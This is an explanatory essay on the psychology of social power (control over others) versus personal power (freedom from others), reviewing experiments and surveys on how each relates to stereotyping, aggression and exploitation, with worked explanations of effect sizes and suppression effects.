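# Social power and personal power: what each does to people, and which kind AI gives

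## The two kinds of power and how psychologists produce and measure them

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of power. Social power is the capacity to influence or control other people and what happens to them, as a manager can with a clerk. This is what "power" usually means in social psychology. Personal power is freedom from other people's influence or control. A person can have either kind without the other. For example, a general may command many soldiers but still have to follow orders.

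People worried about what power does to its holders long before psychologists studied it. Plato wanted to keep out of office anyone who would be tempted to use it for himself, and Lord Acton's remark that power corrupts has become a proverb. Experiments on the question multiplied after 2003, when Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed that power triggers behavioural approach, a tendency to pursue rewards and act without being held back by threats. Much of that work treated power as one thing. If social and personal power affect people differently, researchers can't tell from an experiment that raises both at once which one caused the effect.

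*Differentiating Social and Personal Power* (Lammers, Stoker and Stapel, 2009) defines social power as power over other people and personal power as freedom from other people. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) calls them "influence" and "autonomy" instead, because other psychologists already used "social power" more broadly, for power between people in general. But some researchers treat influence as a result of power rather than a kind of it, and in the psychology of motivation autonomy means acting on values that one holds as one's own. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* (Kim and May, 2025) gives the example of a son who refuses his parents' wish that he become a doctor and then goes into law, which does not interest him either. He has personal power, since he resisted them, but little autonomy in the motivational sense.

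### Four positions

A position can be high or low on each kind of power, which gives four cases.

A ruler whom nobody can remove has a great deal of both social and personal power. His orders determine what happens to his subjects, and no court, parliament or army can hold him accountable.

A closely supervised middle manager has social power but not personal power. She draws up the rota, writes the appraisals and can block a promotion, so a dozen people adjust to her wishes. But her director sets her targets, reads her reports and overrules her when he likes.

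A freelancer may have only personal power. Nobody takes orders from him, but he can turn down a client or take a month off because he has a year's rent in the bank and other clients to call.

An employee with debts and only one possible employer has little social or personal power. No one reports to him, and he can refuse very little that his boss asks.

The freelancer and the employee differ in dependence, which is how much a person needs what someone else controls, given what they could get elsewhere. Savings reduce the need, and other clients provide an alternative. Wanting the thing less also reduces dependence. The psychologists Bernd Simon and Penelope Oakes hold that people's identities shape which resources they value. Overbeck (2010), in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, illustrates their theory with her own example, which is essentially about two junior lecturers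 facing the same tenure committee. The committee's vote is a threat to the one who lives for her career. The committee has much less power over the other, who regards the post as just a job and cares about his painting.

Both kinds of power come in degrees, and both depend on the other people involved. The middle manager is free of her staff, who cannot dismiss her, but far from free of her director. Her personal power depends on everyone who has power over her, while her social power depends on whom she has power over. It therefore makes little sense to infer a person's power from a job title.

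Researchers have used the four cases in experiments. *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power*, a set of studies of what people expect from the powerful, used four portraits of a man called John. In some versions John could do as he liked and make free decisions, and in others he could not. In some he directed employees, and in others he had nobody under him. Each reader saw one of the four combinations. None of the combinations is self-contradictory, which is a minimum requirement if the two kinds of power are separate concepts.

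### How the usual definitions hide the two parts

Adam Galinsky and colleagues defined power in 2003 as the ability to control resources, one's own and others'. This definition covers both personal and social power but combines them into a single quantity, so a person with plenty of one and none of the other counts as moderately powerful. Other definitions only imply control over one's own resources, through an adjective. Susan Fiske and Jennifer Berdahl write of "relative control over another's valued outcomes", and Keltner and colleagues of a "relative capacity" to modify others' states. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, prefers "asymmetric control over valued resources" and makes clear that she means social power.

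The words "relative" and "asymmetric" go back to a comparison that John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set out in 1959, in which each party's dependence on the other is compared and the less dependent party has the power. Subtracting one party's dependence from the other's leaves out how dependent each one is. Suppose that dependence runs from 0 to 10. One shop depends on its wholesaler at 8, and the wholesaler depends on the shop at 6. Another shop depends on its wholesaler at 3, and that wholesaler depends on the shop at 1. Both wholesalers are ahead by 2. But the first could ruin its shop and would itself suffer badly from a break, because the two are interdependent, meaning that each party's results rest partly on what the other does. The second has only a slight hold on its shop and hardly needs it. A definition by relative control gives the two wholesalers the same score, although the first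 has more social power and the second has more personal power.

Laboratory experiments have made the two kinds of power even harder to tell apart. Overbeck observes that psychologists have tended to study the extreme case, in which the powerless party depends entirely on the powerful one and the powerful one depends on nobody. This amounts to comparing the ruler with the indebted employee and leaving out the manager and the freelancer, the only two who could show which kind of power matters.

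Researchers disagree about what personal power means. An older tradition contrasts "power over", the control of others, with "power to", the ability to carry out an action, and Overbeck equates personal power with "power to". Tost similarly describes it, after Bertrand Russell, as the ability to bring about the effects one intends. This is broader than freedom from other people. A woman who learns to mend her own car gains "power to" in any case, but she gains freedom from others only if she used to rely on a mechanic, or on a brother-in-law who expected favours in return. Most experiments on personal power use the narrower sense, freedom from others, which is a clear opposite of social power because it means being free of others' hold rather than having a hold on them.

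### Terms that sound alike

Management writers often contrast "position power", which comes from rank and its authority to reward and punish, with "personal power", which comes from expertise or charm. The contrast draws on John French and Bertram Raven's 1959 list of the bases of power: reward, coercion, legitimate position, expertise, and the attraction that makes others want to please or resemble someone. All five are sources of influence over other people, so an engineer whose colleagues follow her advice because she knows the most has "personal power" in the management sense and social power in the psychologists' sense. The list doesn't cover whether she is free from her colleagues.

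Personalised and socialised power are a different pair of terms, from the work of David McClelland and David Winter in the early 1970s. They describe what people want power for. Personalised power serves the holder's own status and prestige, while socialised power benefits others. Social and personal power can each be used for either purpose. A charity director and an extortionist both have social power, and a free person can use her freedom to drink or to help her neighbours. Even specialists can easily confuse the two distinctions. The first portraits of John described the influential version as "a leader for others" and said that people did not get in the autonomous version's way. The researchers came to suspect that the first sounded helpful and the second selfish, so for their last study they removed both phrases and wrote simply that John could control other people, or had control over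 his own life.

Cameron Anderson, Oliver John and Dacher Keltner published the Personal Sense of Power Scale in 2012 to measure people's perception of their ability to influence others. "Personal" in the name means only that respondents judge their own case, not that the scale measures personal power. Its eight statements include "If I want to, I get to make the decisions" and, with reversed scoring, "My ideas and opinions are often ignored". Leach, Weick and Lammers used the scale to measure social power in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, as did Lai (2023) in *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions*.

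Kim and May doubt that the scale cleanly measures even that. Other people may listen to someone and then do as they please, and a person may "get to make the decisions" only within limits someone else has set. When they gave 220 people the scale along with their own two measures, it correlated at about 0.26 with social power and 0.27 with personal power, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. So although the scale's wording leans towards influence, a high score is weak evidence of either kind of power, including in studies that treat it as a measure of social power.

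### Producing power in an experiment

To learn what power causes, researchers need to assign it at random. The easiest way, and by far the most common, is the recall task, in which people write about a past episode of having or lacking power. Researchers usually use the instructions that Galinsky and colleagues introduced in 2003. They ask participants to recall an incident in which they had power over someone, explain that this means controlling what the other person could get or being in a position to evaluate them, and have participants describe what happened and how they felt. The writing takes one to seven minutes. Researchers assume that almost everyone has felt powerful at some time and that remembering the episode brings back the state of mind.

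Studies commonly ask the high-power group to recall having power over another person and the low-power group to recall an incident in which someone else had power over them, as *Shape–Trait Consistency*, a study of consumers, did. These prompts are not opposites, because a person who controls no one can still be free of others' control. The first group thinks about social power and the second about a lack of personal power, so a difference between them could come from either. *Power shapes power construal* kept both prompts on social power by having its powerless group recall a moment when they could not control resources or influence and evaluate others.

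Leach and colleagues used four prompts to separate the two kinds of power completely. Participants wrote about an event in which they had control over others, had no control over others, were free of others' control, or were under it. Kim and May gave each participant two writing tasks, one on personal power and one on social power, in varying order. Each task had a high or a low version, so the study covered the same four positions. Researchers dispute how well recall tasks do what they are meant to do. Sturm and Antonakis object in *Interpersonal Power* that the purpose of such tasks is easy to guess, and the remembered episodes may also differ in how pleasant they were.

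Role assignment gives people a position instead of asking them to remember one. In some studies they play a supervisor or an employee, or only imagine doing so. In others the role has real consequences, and for these Sturm and Antonakis recommend the dictator game, which comes from economics. The experimenter picks one player at random to divide a sum of money with a recipient, who must accept the division. The experimenter can raise or lower the player's power over others by changing the number of recipients or the options available to the player.

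The player in the standard dictator game, however, has both kinds of power. He decides what the recipient gets, and he is also free from other people's influence, since the game is usually anonymous and nobody can answer back. Sturm and Antonakis mention possible variants in which a third party can punish the player or he risks getting caught. Such a change would reduce his personal power but leave his social power intact, putting him in a position similar to the middle manager's. Researchers would need to compare these variants with the standard game to tell which kind of power made dictators stingy.

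### Measuring power by questionnaire

Questionnaires measure how much power people feel they have, either in general or in the episode they have just described. Respondents usually rate their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale, and the researcher averages the ratings. The statements vary a good deal.

| Study | Items for social power | Items for personal power |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* (about people in general) | "influence other people"; "are responsible for other people" | "can follow their own wishes or desires"; "are independent from other people" |
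| Leach and colleagues (about a recalled episode) | how much control one had over what happened to someone else | how much control one had over what happened to oneself |
| Kim and May | "People take orders from me"; "I dictate what others do" | "I can ignore others when I make my decisions"; "I have full control over what I do" |
| Lai | "I can easily get other people to do what I want" | "I feel free to do what I wish"; "I feel I have great control over what happens in my life" |

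The items in the top row come from the scales of Lammers and colleagues, which had four statements for each kind of power. Their influence items include leading people and being responsible for them. Kim and May's social-power items are harsher and deal only with orders and adjustment. A primary-school teacher might score high on Lammers's items and low on Kim and May's, yet published papers would call both social power.

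The personal-power column also mixes two ideas. Ignoring others when making decisions reflects freedom from other people. Feeling in control of one's life is closer to personal control, the belief that one directs one's own life. Many studies measure personal control separately, and illness or bad luck can take it away without anyone else interfering.

Questionnaires also can't establish what caused what. Someone who reports having great influence and treats people badly may have changed after gaining influence, or may have sought it because he was already that sort of person. People's sense of their power may also differ from the power they hold. Tost points to research on people who have real power over others but feel powerless.

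### Neutral conditions and effect sizes

Suppose that people who recalled high power score 5 on a measure of selfishness and people who recalled low power score 3. Power may have made the first group more selfish, powerlessness may have made the second group more considerate, or both. Only a neutral condition, a comparison group that recalls neither having nor lacking power, can show which. If the neutral group scores 3, high power raised selfishness; if it scores 5, low power lowered it; and if it scores 4, both happened.

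The neutral group most often writes about a recent trip to the grocery store, or about what they did the day before. Leach and colleagues used the shopping trip but acknowledged that no adequately validated neutral condition existed for their purpose. The shopping trip works well enough for social power, since shoppers rarely have power over anyone. It is less clearly neutral for personal power, because a person choosing what she likes in a store is, in a small way, acting independently of others. If the neutral group already feels free, the effect of high personal power will look weaker than it is.

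Researchers state the size of a gap between groups as an effect size, so that they can compare studies that used different scales. The commonest is Cohen's d:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals within the groups spread around their average. If one group averages 4.5, the other 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the same half-point gap gives a d of 0.2. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, a person drawn at random from the higher group outscores one from the lower group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. At 0.8, it is about 71 times. Hedges' g, which Leach and colleagues report, is d corrected for small samples. With twenty people in each group, it is about 2 per cent lower than d.

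An effect size from one study is an estimate, so researchers usually report a 95 per cent confidence interval around it. If the study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. When the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference. Small samples give wide intervals, and smaller effects take much larger samples to detect. With the usual statistical test, a researcher needs about 26 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8, and nearly 400 in each group if the true difference is 0.2.

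## The view that freedom from other people is what breeds stereotyping

Stereotyping someone means judging them by beliefs about their group instead of by what one knows, or could find out, about them. The opposite, individuation, is noticing and remembering what sets one person apart from another. In the 1990s some social psychologists argued that power makes people stereotype. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel argued in *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* that only personal power, which is freedom from other people, has this effect, and that social power, which is control over other people, makes a person stereotype less.

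### Why powerful people might not look closely

Susan Fiske made the general argument in *Controlling other people* (1993), giving three reasons why powerful people pay little attention to those below them and so fall back on stereotypes. They don't need to pay attention, because their own outcomes don't depend on those people. They often can't, because a boss with thirty employees must keep track of thirty people, while each employee has one boss. And those with a strong need for dominance may not want to. Fiske added that stereotyping is a way of exerting control, since it justifies the existing order, so power and stereotyping reinforce each other.

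Her reasons involve different kinds of power. A boss who does not need his employees is free of them, which is personal power. A boss who has too many employees to keep track of is overloaded because of his social power, and the problem grows with every person he commands. The need for dominance is a trait that someone brings to the job. If lack of need is the main cause of stereotyping, a freelancer who answers to nobody should stereotype as readily as any boss. If overload is the main cause, a middle manager with a large staff should stereotype most, however closely her director supervises her.

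Stephanie Goodwin, Fiske and two colleagues published experiments on the argument in 2000. Overbeck and Park describe and criticise these experiments in *When Power Does Not Corrupt* (2001). In one experiment, participants read the files of high-school students who were applying for internships. Some participants had a 30 per cent say in the decision and others had none. Two of the files contained details that fitted a stereotype of Hispanic people. Participants with a say spent relatively more of their reading time on details that fitted the stereotype.

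In another of these experiments, participants rated how much they liked various college subjects and personality traits. They then learned the subject and traits of four people who would have either less power than them or more. The powerless participants liked or disliked these people almost entirely for their traits. The powerful participants gave a person's subject, which is a group label, as much weight as traits, and they gave traits less weight than the powerless did.

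There is some evidence from workplaces too. In *Power can increase stereotyping*, a 2010 study of the hotel industry, managers and their subordinates judged how well a member of another social group would suit a job. Only the managers' judgments depended on whether the job fitted the group's stereotype. But managers usually have more social and personal power than their subordinates, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. The internship experiment has the same weakness, because the participants with a say had some control over the applicants and needed nothing from them.

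An older experiment comes closer to separating control over others from freedom from them. Overbeck and Park report a 1982 study in which Ng made a powerful group's power less secure. Its members then favoured the other side when sharing out rewards, although they might be expected to favour their own. People with insecure power still control others for the moment but are more exposed to them. Ng measured how people shared out rewards, not how they judged individuals, so this is only indirect support for the idea that freedom from others causes stereotyping.

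### Powerful people who paid attention

Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park doubted that power over others necessarily makes people careless about them. A manager generally has duties towards her staff that she can hardly carry out if she knows nothing about them. Overbeck and Park tested this with a role play in which 82 students at the University of Colorado exchanged e-mails as either professors or students. Each participant believed that four other participants were writing back, but the researchers had scripted every message.

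The professors' only duty was to deal with requests. In one, a student called Jim Smith asked to meet on Friday morning about a paper due on Monday, because he was playing golf in the afternoon. The professor was free only in the afternoon and had to decide what to do. Participants in the student role made the same request and received a refusal in which the professor was the one playing golf. Each message contained one fact relevant to the request, such as Jim's late start, and one irrelevant fact, such as his past on the amateur golf circuit. Each of the four characters was also consistently irresponsible, rigid, competent or unintelligent.

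After twelve messages, participants wrote down every fact they could remember and who it was about. They then matched a list of the facts to the characters' names, rated each character's traits, and rated how alike the characters were. The professors did better on all four tasks. On average, they recalled 5.76 of the twelve relevant facts, while the students recalled 1.59, a very large difference (d of about 1.6). The professors also saw the characters as less alike.

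Part of the gap between professors and students may have come from the task, because professors had to read a request before answering it, while students read decisions that were already final. In a second experiment, with 84 participants playing judges and attorneys, Overbeck and Park therefore had the attorneys summarise each reply and write what they would do next. The judges still did better, but the gaps on relevant facts narrowed by a third to a half.

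| Experiment by Overbeck and Park | Relevant facts recalled: powerful / powerless | Relevant facts matched to the right person: powerful / powerless |
|---|---|---|
| Professors and students | 5.76 / 1.59 of 12 | 8.48 / 4.68 of 12 |
| Judges and attorneys | 5.34 / 2.55 of 12 | 8.34 / 6.28 of 12 |
| Judges and attorneys, with court business added | 4.65 / 3.56 of 6 | 5.14 / 5.07 of 6 |

In the last experiment, with 86 participants, the judges had to decide matters of court administration as well as answer attorneys. For example, they decided whether to move all family cases to Tuesdays and Thursdays after a colleague retired. The attorneys read the same memos but only had to summarise the decisions. The judges now spent an average of 231 seconds on each e-mail exchange, against 562 for the attorneys. They still remembered more of the relevant facts, but they were no better at saying who had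 written what. Both groups matched about 85 per cent of the relevant facts correctly, so the judges had little room to do better. The attorneys were better at noticing which characters resembled each other.

Overload alone does not explain the change. In a further study, Overbeck and Park had participants rehearse digits while they dealt with the e-mails, and the powerful participants kept their advantage. Overbeck and Park concluded that the change depends on what a powerful person's duties are. Judges who had only attorneys to think about learned who the attorneys were, while judges who also had a court to run divided their attention.

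The timings also weaken the earlier experiments by Goodwin and colleagues. The judges spent less than half as long on the e-mails as the attorneys did and remembered more, so reading time is a poor guide to what someone takes in. However, Overbeck and Park did not measure stereotyping, and their characters belonged to no particular social group, so participants had no stereotype to apply. Many psychologists place stereotyping and individuation at opposite ends of one scale, but others dispute that more of one means less of the other.

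Psychologists use two court cases to illustrate the effects of power. In one, a welder sued Jacksonville Shipyards over a workplace hostile to women, where her superiors seem to have seen women as a type. In the other, Ann Hopkins sued the accountancy firm Price Waterhouse after it did not make her a partner. Overbeck and Park point out that her superiors knew very well what she was like. They objected that her dress and manner were not feminine enough. A boss can pay close attention to an employee and still hold her to a stereotype.

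### Separating the two kinds of power

By 2001, then, there was evidence that powerful people neglect individuals and evidence that they attend to them unusually well. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel proposed that the answer depends on the kind of power. Their argument has three steps:

1. Social power goes with interdependence. Someone who controls others is in a relationship with them, and what she achieves depends partly on what they do.
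2. Personal power goes with independence. Someone who is free of others can reach his goals whatever they do.
3. People who are tied to others have reason to see them as individuals, and people who are not can make do with stereotypes.

On this view, the two kinds of power should have opposite effects on stereotyping but the same effect on any behaviour that doesn't depend on ties to other people. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel chose behavioural approach as their example of such behaviour, since both kinds of power give a person room to act.

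This theory is stronger than the claim that power corrupts, because it could explain why the earlier results conflicted. Participants who only read about people they would never meet had no ties to them, so they stereotyped. Overbeck and Park's professors dealt with the same four people for an hour and decided what happened to them, so they saw each one as an individual.

Lammers, Stoker and Stapel's first test of the prediction was an experiment with 113 people. Leach and colleagues, who later reanalysed part of the data, describe the participants as students at a European university, about two thirds women, with an average age of 21. One group recalled and wrote about having control over others, another about being free of others' control, and a third about a neutral event. Participants then reported how much influence and how much autonomy they had felt in the episode. As the theory predicted,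 the two kinds of power pushed stereotyping in opposite directions and behavioural approach in the same direction.

With 113 people in three groups, each group has about 38 members, too few to reliably detect a standardized difference (d) below about 0.65. If the true d is 0.2, the chance of detecting it is about one in seven. A small experiment that does find a difference is therefore likely to overstate it. A later replication with 295 participants found a considerably smaller difference in stereotyping. Stapel lost his university post in 2011 for fabricating data.

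The experiment also had no groups who recalled a lack of power. It could show how thinking about being free affects stereotyping, but not whether people under someone else's control stereotype less than usual, as the theory implies. It did not combine the two kinds of power either, so it did not test people like the ruler, who has both. If the two kinds have opposite effects, how much he stereotypes should depend on which effect is larger.

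The second test was a large field study. The effects of the two kinds of power are harder to separate outside the laboratory, because people who have one kind tend to have some of the other. Suppose that, in standard deviations, each step up in social power lowers stereotyping by 0.3, each step up in personal power raises it by 0.3, and the two correlate at 0.5. A researcher who measures only social power will find a link with stereotyping of −0.3 + (0.5 × 0.3) = −0.15, half the true effect. One who measures only personal power will find +0.15, and one who adds the two together as "power" will find no link. Statisticians call this suppression. When two correlated causes have opposite effects on an outcome, each looks weaker until both are measured together.

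Lammers, Stoker and Stapel found, as in the experiment, that the two kinds of power were linked to stereotyping in opposite directions and to behavioural approach in the same direction. This makes it less likely that the pattern came from something peculiar to writing about a memory. But it doesn't show whether the power or the stereotyping came first, since people who see others as types may prefer work that doesn't involve dealing with them.

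### Does control over others create ties to them?

The first step of the theory, that social power creates interdependence, is the most open to question. Someone can have power over other people without needing anything from them. An official who decides claims for disability benefit has a great deal of power over the claimants, but she is paid the same whatever happens to them. Whether social power usually creates interdependence depends on the positions in which people hold it.

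There are reasons to think that powerful people often depend on others. A head of department gets results through her staff, and if they work badly, she fails. Overbeck and Park cite the sociologists Gary Hamilton and Nicole Biggart, who argued in 1985 that powerful people have to obey the expectations attached to their role. If a chief executive ignores those expectations, employees may stop following orders or the board may dismiss him, and even a despot needs someone to protect him.

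However, people depend on particular others. The despot needs his guards but can take less interest in the peasants. The closely supervised middle manager depends above all on her director, so her lack of personal power gives her a reason to study him, not her staff. Predicting whom a person will stereotype therefore requires knowing whom she depends on as well as how much of each kind of power she has.

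It also matters whether a powerful person can easily replace the people under her. A warehouse supervisor with forty temporary packers, any of whom an agency can replace by the next morning, depends heavily on having packers but hardly at all on any one of them. A head chef whose only pastry cook is about to resign also has social power but, unlike the supervisor, has a strong incentive to learn what that particular cook wants. Overbeck and Park similarly expect bosses in schools, law firms and service businesses to attend to individuals, because a boss there succeeds by getting good work out of particular people. They suggest that manufacturers may be more likely to see workers as "interchangeable cogs". Overbeck and Park did not test this distinction, and the hotel managers who followed stereotypes worked in a service business. However, those managers were judging someone's suitability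 for a job, not a person they already relied on.

Overbeck and Park's own results are a problem for the idea that dependence makes the powerful attentive. They designed the role play so that the professors and judges needed nothing from the students and attorneys. These participants had social power without interdependence in the strict sense, yet they still individuated the people under them. Responsibility seems a better explanation. In a pilot study, participants whose power was emphasised more strongly reported feeling more responsible for the people under them and more concerned with their needs. A sense of duty could make a powerful person attentive even to people she can easily replace. But it can also direct her attention elsewhere, as it did for the judges who had a court to run.

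A 21-year-old student is more likely to have looked after children or captained a team than to have fired an employee, so when researchers ask students in the recall task for a memory of controlling others, many may remember looking after people. If so, we would learn about responsible social power from the experiment, but little about the warehouse supervisor.

Leach and colleagues provide a rough check on whether people feel tied down when they control others. They combined the 2009 experiment with later data in which participants rated how much control they had over what happened to them. People who recalled having power over others had felt less in control of their own outcomes than people who recalled being free (g = −0.70). They differed little from people who recalled a neutral event (g = −0.09), though the confidence interval, from −0.69 to 0.51, is wide enough to include a fairly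 large difference either way. These ratings do not measure dependence directly, but they show no sign that controlling others leaves a person less free than usual.

The recall task also assumes that a memory of having power can reduce stereotyping by putting someone in a general frame of mind in which other people matter as individuals. Someone who remembers having power over a younger brother may have depended on his cooperation, but she does not depend on the strangers an experimenter then asks her to judge. The assumption may be true, but it differs from the practical claim that bosses need to know their staff, and evidence for one does not support the other.

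The second half of the theory, that freedom increases stereotyping, needs separate evidence. People who don't need others have one less reason to look at them closely, but they may still do so out of curiosity or affection, or because they have time to spare. Overbeck and Park mention a 1997 experiment in which Ric found that people he had deprived of personal control relied more on stereotypes than people who kept it. Personal control is not the same as personal power, but the result runs against the idea that independence makes people careless. Overbeck and Park also gave participants in their first two experiments an eleven-item questionnaire on their sense of personal power. Scores did not predict how well participants individuated others, though the items were too inconsistent with one another for this to count for much.

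## The view that power over others corrupts and control over one's own life does not

Lammers, Stoker and Stapel attributed stereotyping to freedom from other people. Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018), in *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not*, attributed aggression and exploitation to power over other people. They argue that a high position gives people both this social power and personal control, the belief that they steer their own lives. In their view, social power makes people treat others worse and personal control makes them treat others better, so whether a promoted employee becomes a bully depends on which effect is larger.

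Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that great men are usually bad men even when they only have influence, and that formal authority makes them worse. In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis, who ran some of the first experiments on Acton's idea, suggested instead that powerful people behave badly because they come to believe that events depend on them. Cislak and colleagues side with Acton and think that this belief does good.

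Their theory would also explain some conflicting findings. Many researchers have found that powerful people exploit others. Yet Anderson, John and Keltner found that people who scored high on their Personal Sense of Power Scale were more generous and no more inclined to exploit others. High scorers also tended to feel in control of their lives. If the scale measures both social power and personal control, and these have opposite effects on behavior, the effects could cancel out.

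### Why control over one's life might make people kinder

Cislak and colleagues draw on self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's theory of motivation. It holds that everyone needs autonomy, which here means the opposite of acting under pressure from rewards, threats or guilt.

The theory links autonomy to helpfulness through the values people adopt. People naturally pick up the values of those around them, and if nobody forces these values on them, they can think them over and come to hold them sincerely. Most societies approve of helping and disapprove of harming, so the values people adopt this way are mostly kind. Under pressure, people may obey without agreeing, and some rebel to win back a sense of control. For example, researchers have found that children of controlling parents value honesty less and have more reason to hide the truth.

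Donald, Bradshaw and colleagues (2021), in *Paths to the Light and Dark Sides of Human Nature*, pooled 167 studies of autonomy and pressure, with 75,546 participants. Autonomy correlated at 0.28 with prosocial outcomes such as helping, giving to charity and feeling empathy, which is fairly large for psychology. Its correlation with antisocial outcomes such as violence and prejudice was only −0.08. This shrank to −0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.08, after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

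The weak link with antisocial outcomes matters because Cislak and colleagues measured verbal aggression and exploitation, both antisocial. People who help more do not necessarily harm less, since prosocial and antisocial outcomes correlated at only −0.12 in the pooled studies, and the confidence interval included zero.

The link with helping may also look stronger than it is. The studies measured autonomy in three ways:

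- Studies of people's motives, which asked whether they acted out of interest or conviction, gave a correlation of 0.32.
- Studies that asked whether people felt autonomous gave 0.26.
- Studies that asked whether parents, teachers or others gave people room to choose gave 0.18.

When the motive is to help, part of the correlation is built in, because people who enjoy helping do more of it. The 0.18 figure is probably a better guide to what happens when other people leave someone free.

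Most of this evidence is correlational. The few studies that followed people over time found a correlation of 0.25 between autonomy and later helpfulness, which suggests that autonomy comes first. Only six reports described experiments that raised autonomy and then measured helping. Their pooled effect was d = 1.32, but the confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 2.74, so we can't tell whether the effect is very large or zero.

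Donald and colleagues also warn against confusing autonomy with independence. A monk who has freely vowed obedience has little personal power, because his abbot decides how he spends his day, but he may have a great deal of autonomy. The pooled studies therefore provide little evidence about personal power. One study that Donald and colleagues discuss comes closer to measuring it. Dutch employees reported how much autonomy they had in their jobs, and the researchers found no evidence that those with more autonomy behaved less unethically.

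### Three surveys

Cislak and colleagues tested their argument with three surveys. The largest covered 793 Polish adults, about four fifths of them women, with an average age of 25. Participants rated how much power they had over others on a single scale from 0 to 6. They also answered three items on personal control, such as whether they had little or great control over their lives, and rated five statements about verbal aggression, such as "I can't help getting into arguments when people disagree with me".

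The American survey covered 445 employees recruited online. Its questions about social power were about influence over people and decisions at work. The outcome was exploitativeness, a willingness to use others for one's own benefit, measured with statements such as "It doesn't bother me to benefit at someone else's expense". Most participants were ordinary employees, and only 24 were high-level managers.

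Cislak and colleagues therefore hired an agency to find people at every level for the last survey. Interviewers questioned 557 Polish employees at their workplaces, including 194 assistants or line employees, 201 low- or middle-level managers, and 162 top managers. The survey measured both verbal aggression and exploitativeness.

The table shows how social power and personal control each related to the outcomes. A simple correlation is not adjusted for the other kind of control. A model coefficient is the difference in the outcome associated with one extra point of social power or personal control among people with the same amount of the other.

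| Survey | Outcome | Simple correlation: social power / personal control | Model coefficient: social power / personal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish adults (793) | Verbal aggression | 0.18 / 0.01 | 0.21 / −0.17 |
| American employees (445) | Exploitativeness | 0.09 / −0.06 | 0.11 / −0.12 |
| Polish employees (557) | Verbal aggression | 0.12 / −0.05 | 0.16 / −0.31 (both outcomes combined) |
| Polish employees (557) | Exploitativeness | 0.09 / −0.10 | as above |

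In all three surveys, when the researchers accounted for both kinds of power, people with more social power gave more antisocial answers and people with more personal control gave fewer. The pattern was weakest among the American employees, for whom the confidence interval for personal control ran from −0.24 to just above zero. That result was weaker still when the researchers did not adjust for gender. The effects are also small. The predicted difference in exploitativeness between someone at the bottom of the social-power scale and someone at the top is as large as the difference between American women and American men, who scored 0.66 points higher.

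### How social power and personal control hide each other's effects

Personal control had almost no simple correlation with aggression among the Polish adults, but its coefficient in the model was clearly negative. This is a suppression effect, because social power and personal control are positively correlated but have opposite associations with aggression.

The simplest version of the calculation needs only three correlations. Let P be social power, C personal control and Y the outcome. The effect of C with P held constant, in standard deviations, is:

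effect of C = (r(C,Y) − r(P,C) × r(P,Y)) / (1 − r(P,C)²)

Among the Polish adults, C and Y correlated at 0.01, P and C at 0.44, and P and Y at 0.18. The top line is therefore 0.01 − (0.44 × 0.18) = −0.07, the bottom line is 0.81, and the effect of C is about −0.09. The same formula with P and C swapped gives about 0.22 for social power. Cislak and colleagues' figures differ from these because they used a more elaborate model that allows for imprecise answers, and they reported their results in scale points.

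The negative effect of personal control comes almost entirely from the term that the formula subtracts. People who feel in control of their lives also tend to have more power over others, and people with more power over others report more aggression. We would therefore expect people with high personal control to be more aggressive than average. They are not, so the model assigns personal control a negative effect on aggression.

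Cislak and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of control contributed to the difference in antisocial tendencies between ranks among the Polish employees. People in top posts scored 2.65 points higher on social power than people in line jobs, and each point of social power was associated with 0.16 more points of antisocial tendencies, which gives an increase of 0.42. People in top posts also scored 0.89 points higher on personal control, and each point of personal control was associated with 0.31 fewer points of antisocial tendencies, which gives a decrease of about 0.27.

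| Contribution to antisocial tendencies | Top managers compared with line employees | Low- and middle-level managers compared with line employees |
|---|---|---|
| Through social power | +0.42 | +0.28 |
| Through personal control | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Through anything else about the post | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| Total | +0.24 | +0.07 |

(The published figures are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.)

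Cislak and colleagues found at most a weak corrupting effect of high positions, since the confidence interval of the total effect for top managers runs from −0.01 to 0.48. Comparing people by rank alone shows only small differences. Average verbal aggression was 3.80 among line employees and 4.10 among top managers (d of about 0.25), and average exploitativeness was 3.01 and 3.17 respectively (d of about 0.11). Neither difference was statistically significant.

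On these figures, personal control would offset the effect of social power if it rose about half as much, but among top managers it rose only a third as much. Cislak and colleagues suggest this is because social power comes with the post, while people's sense of control over their lives also depends on things outside work, such as the state of the economy. A new chief executive gains authority over a thousand people on her first day, but if her husband is seriously ill, she may feel no more in control of her life than before.

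Measured in standard deviations, the effect of social power is about 0.25 and that of personal control about −0.30, and their confidence intervals are wide enough that either could be the larger. The raw coefficients of 0.16 and −0.31 make personal control look twice as important because the employees' answers about it varied less, so one point on that scale is larger compared with the typical difference between employees.

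### How much the surveys can establish

Participants in all three surveys described themselves, and nobody observed their behavior. Managers may also have more arguments because employees bring disputes to them, so a manager could agree that she gets into arguments without having become nastier since her promotion. An interviewer questioned the Polish employees at their workplace, where admitting to exploiting people might have felt risky.

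The University of Kent's press release about the research, *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person*, reported that the behaviour of people in high office "veered between the two opposites". The surveys do not support this. Cislak and colleagues questioned each person once and compared different people, so they could not have seen anyone switch between good and bad behaviour.

Like other questionnaires, the surveys can't show what caused what, as Cislak and colleagues acknowledge. Aggressive people may feel powerful because others give way to them. Or something else may affect both personal control and aggression. A man who has fallen behind on his rent is likely to feel that his life is out of his control and to snap at his colleagues, and paying his debts might fix both problems. If so, giving him more say over his life in some other way would not make him kinder.

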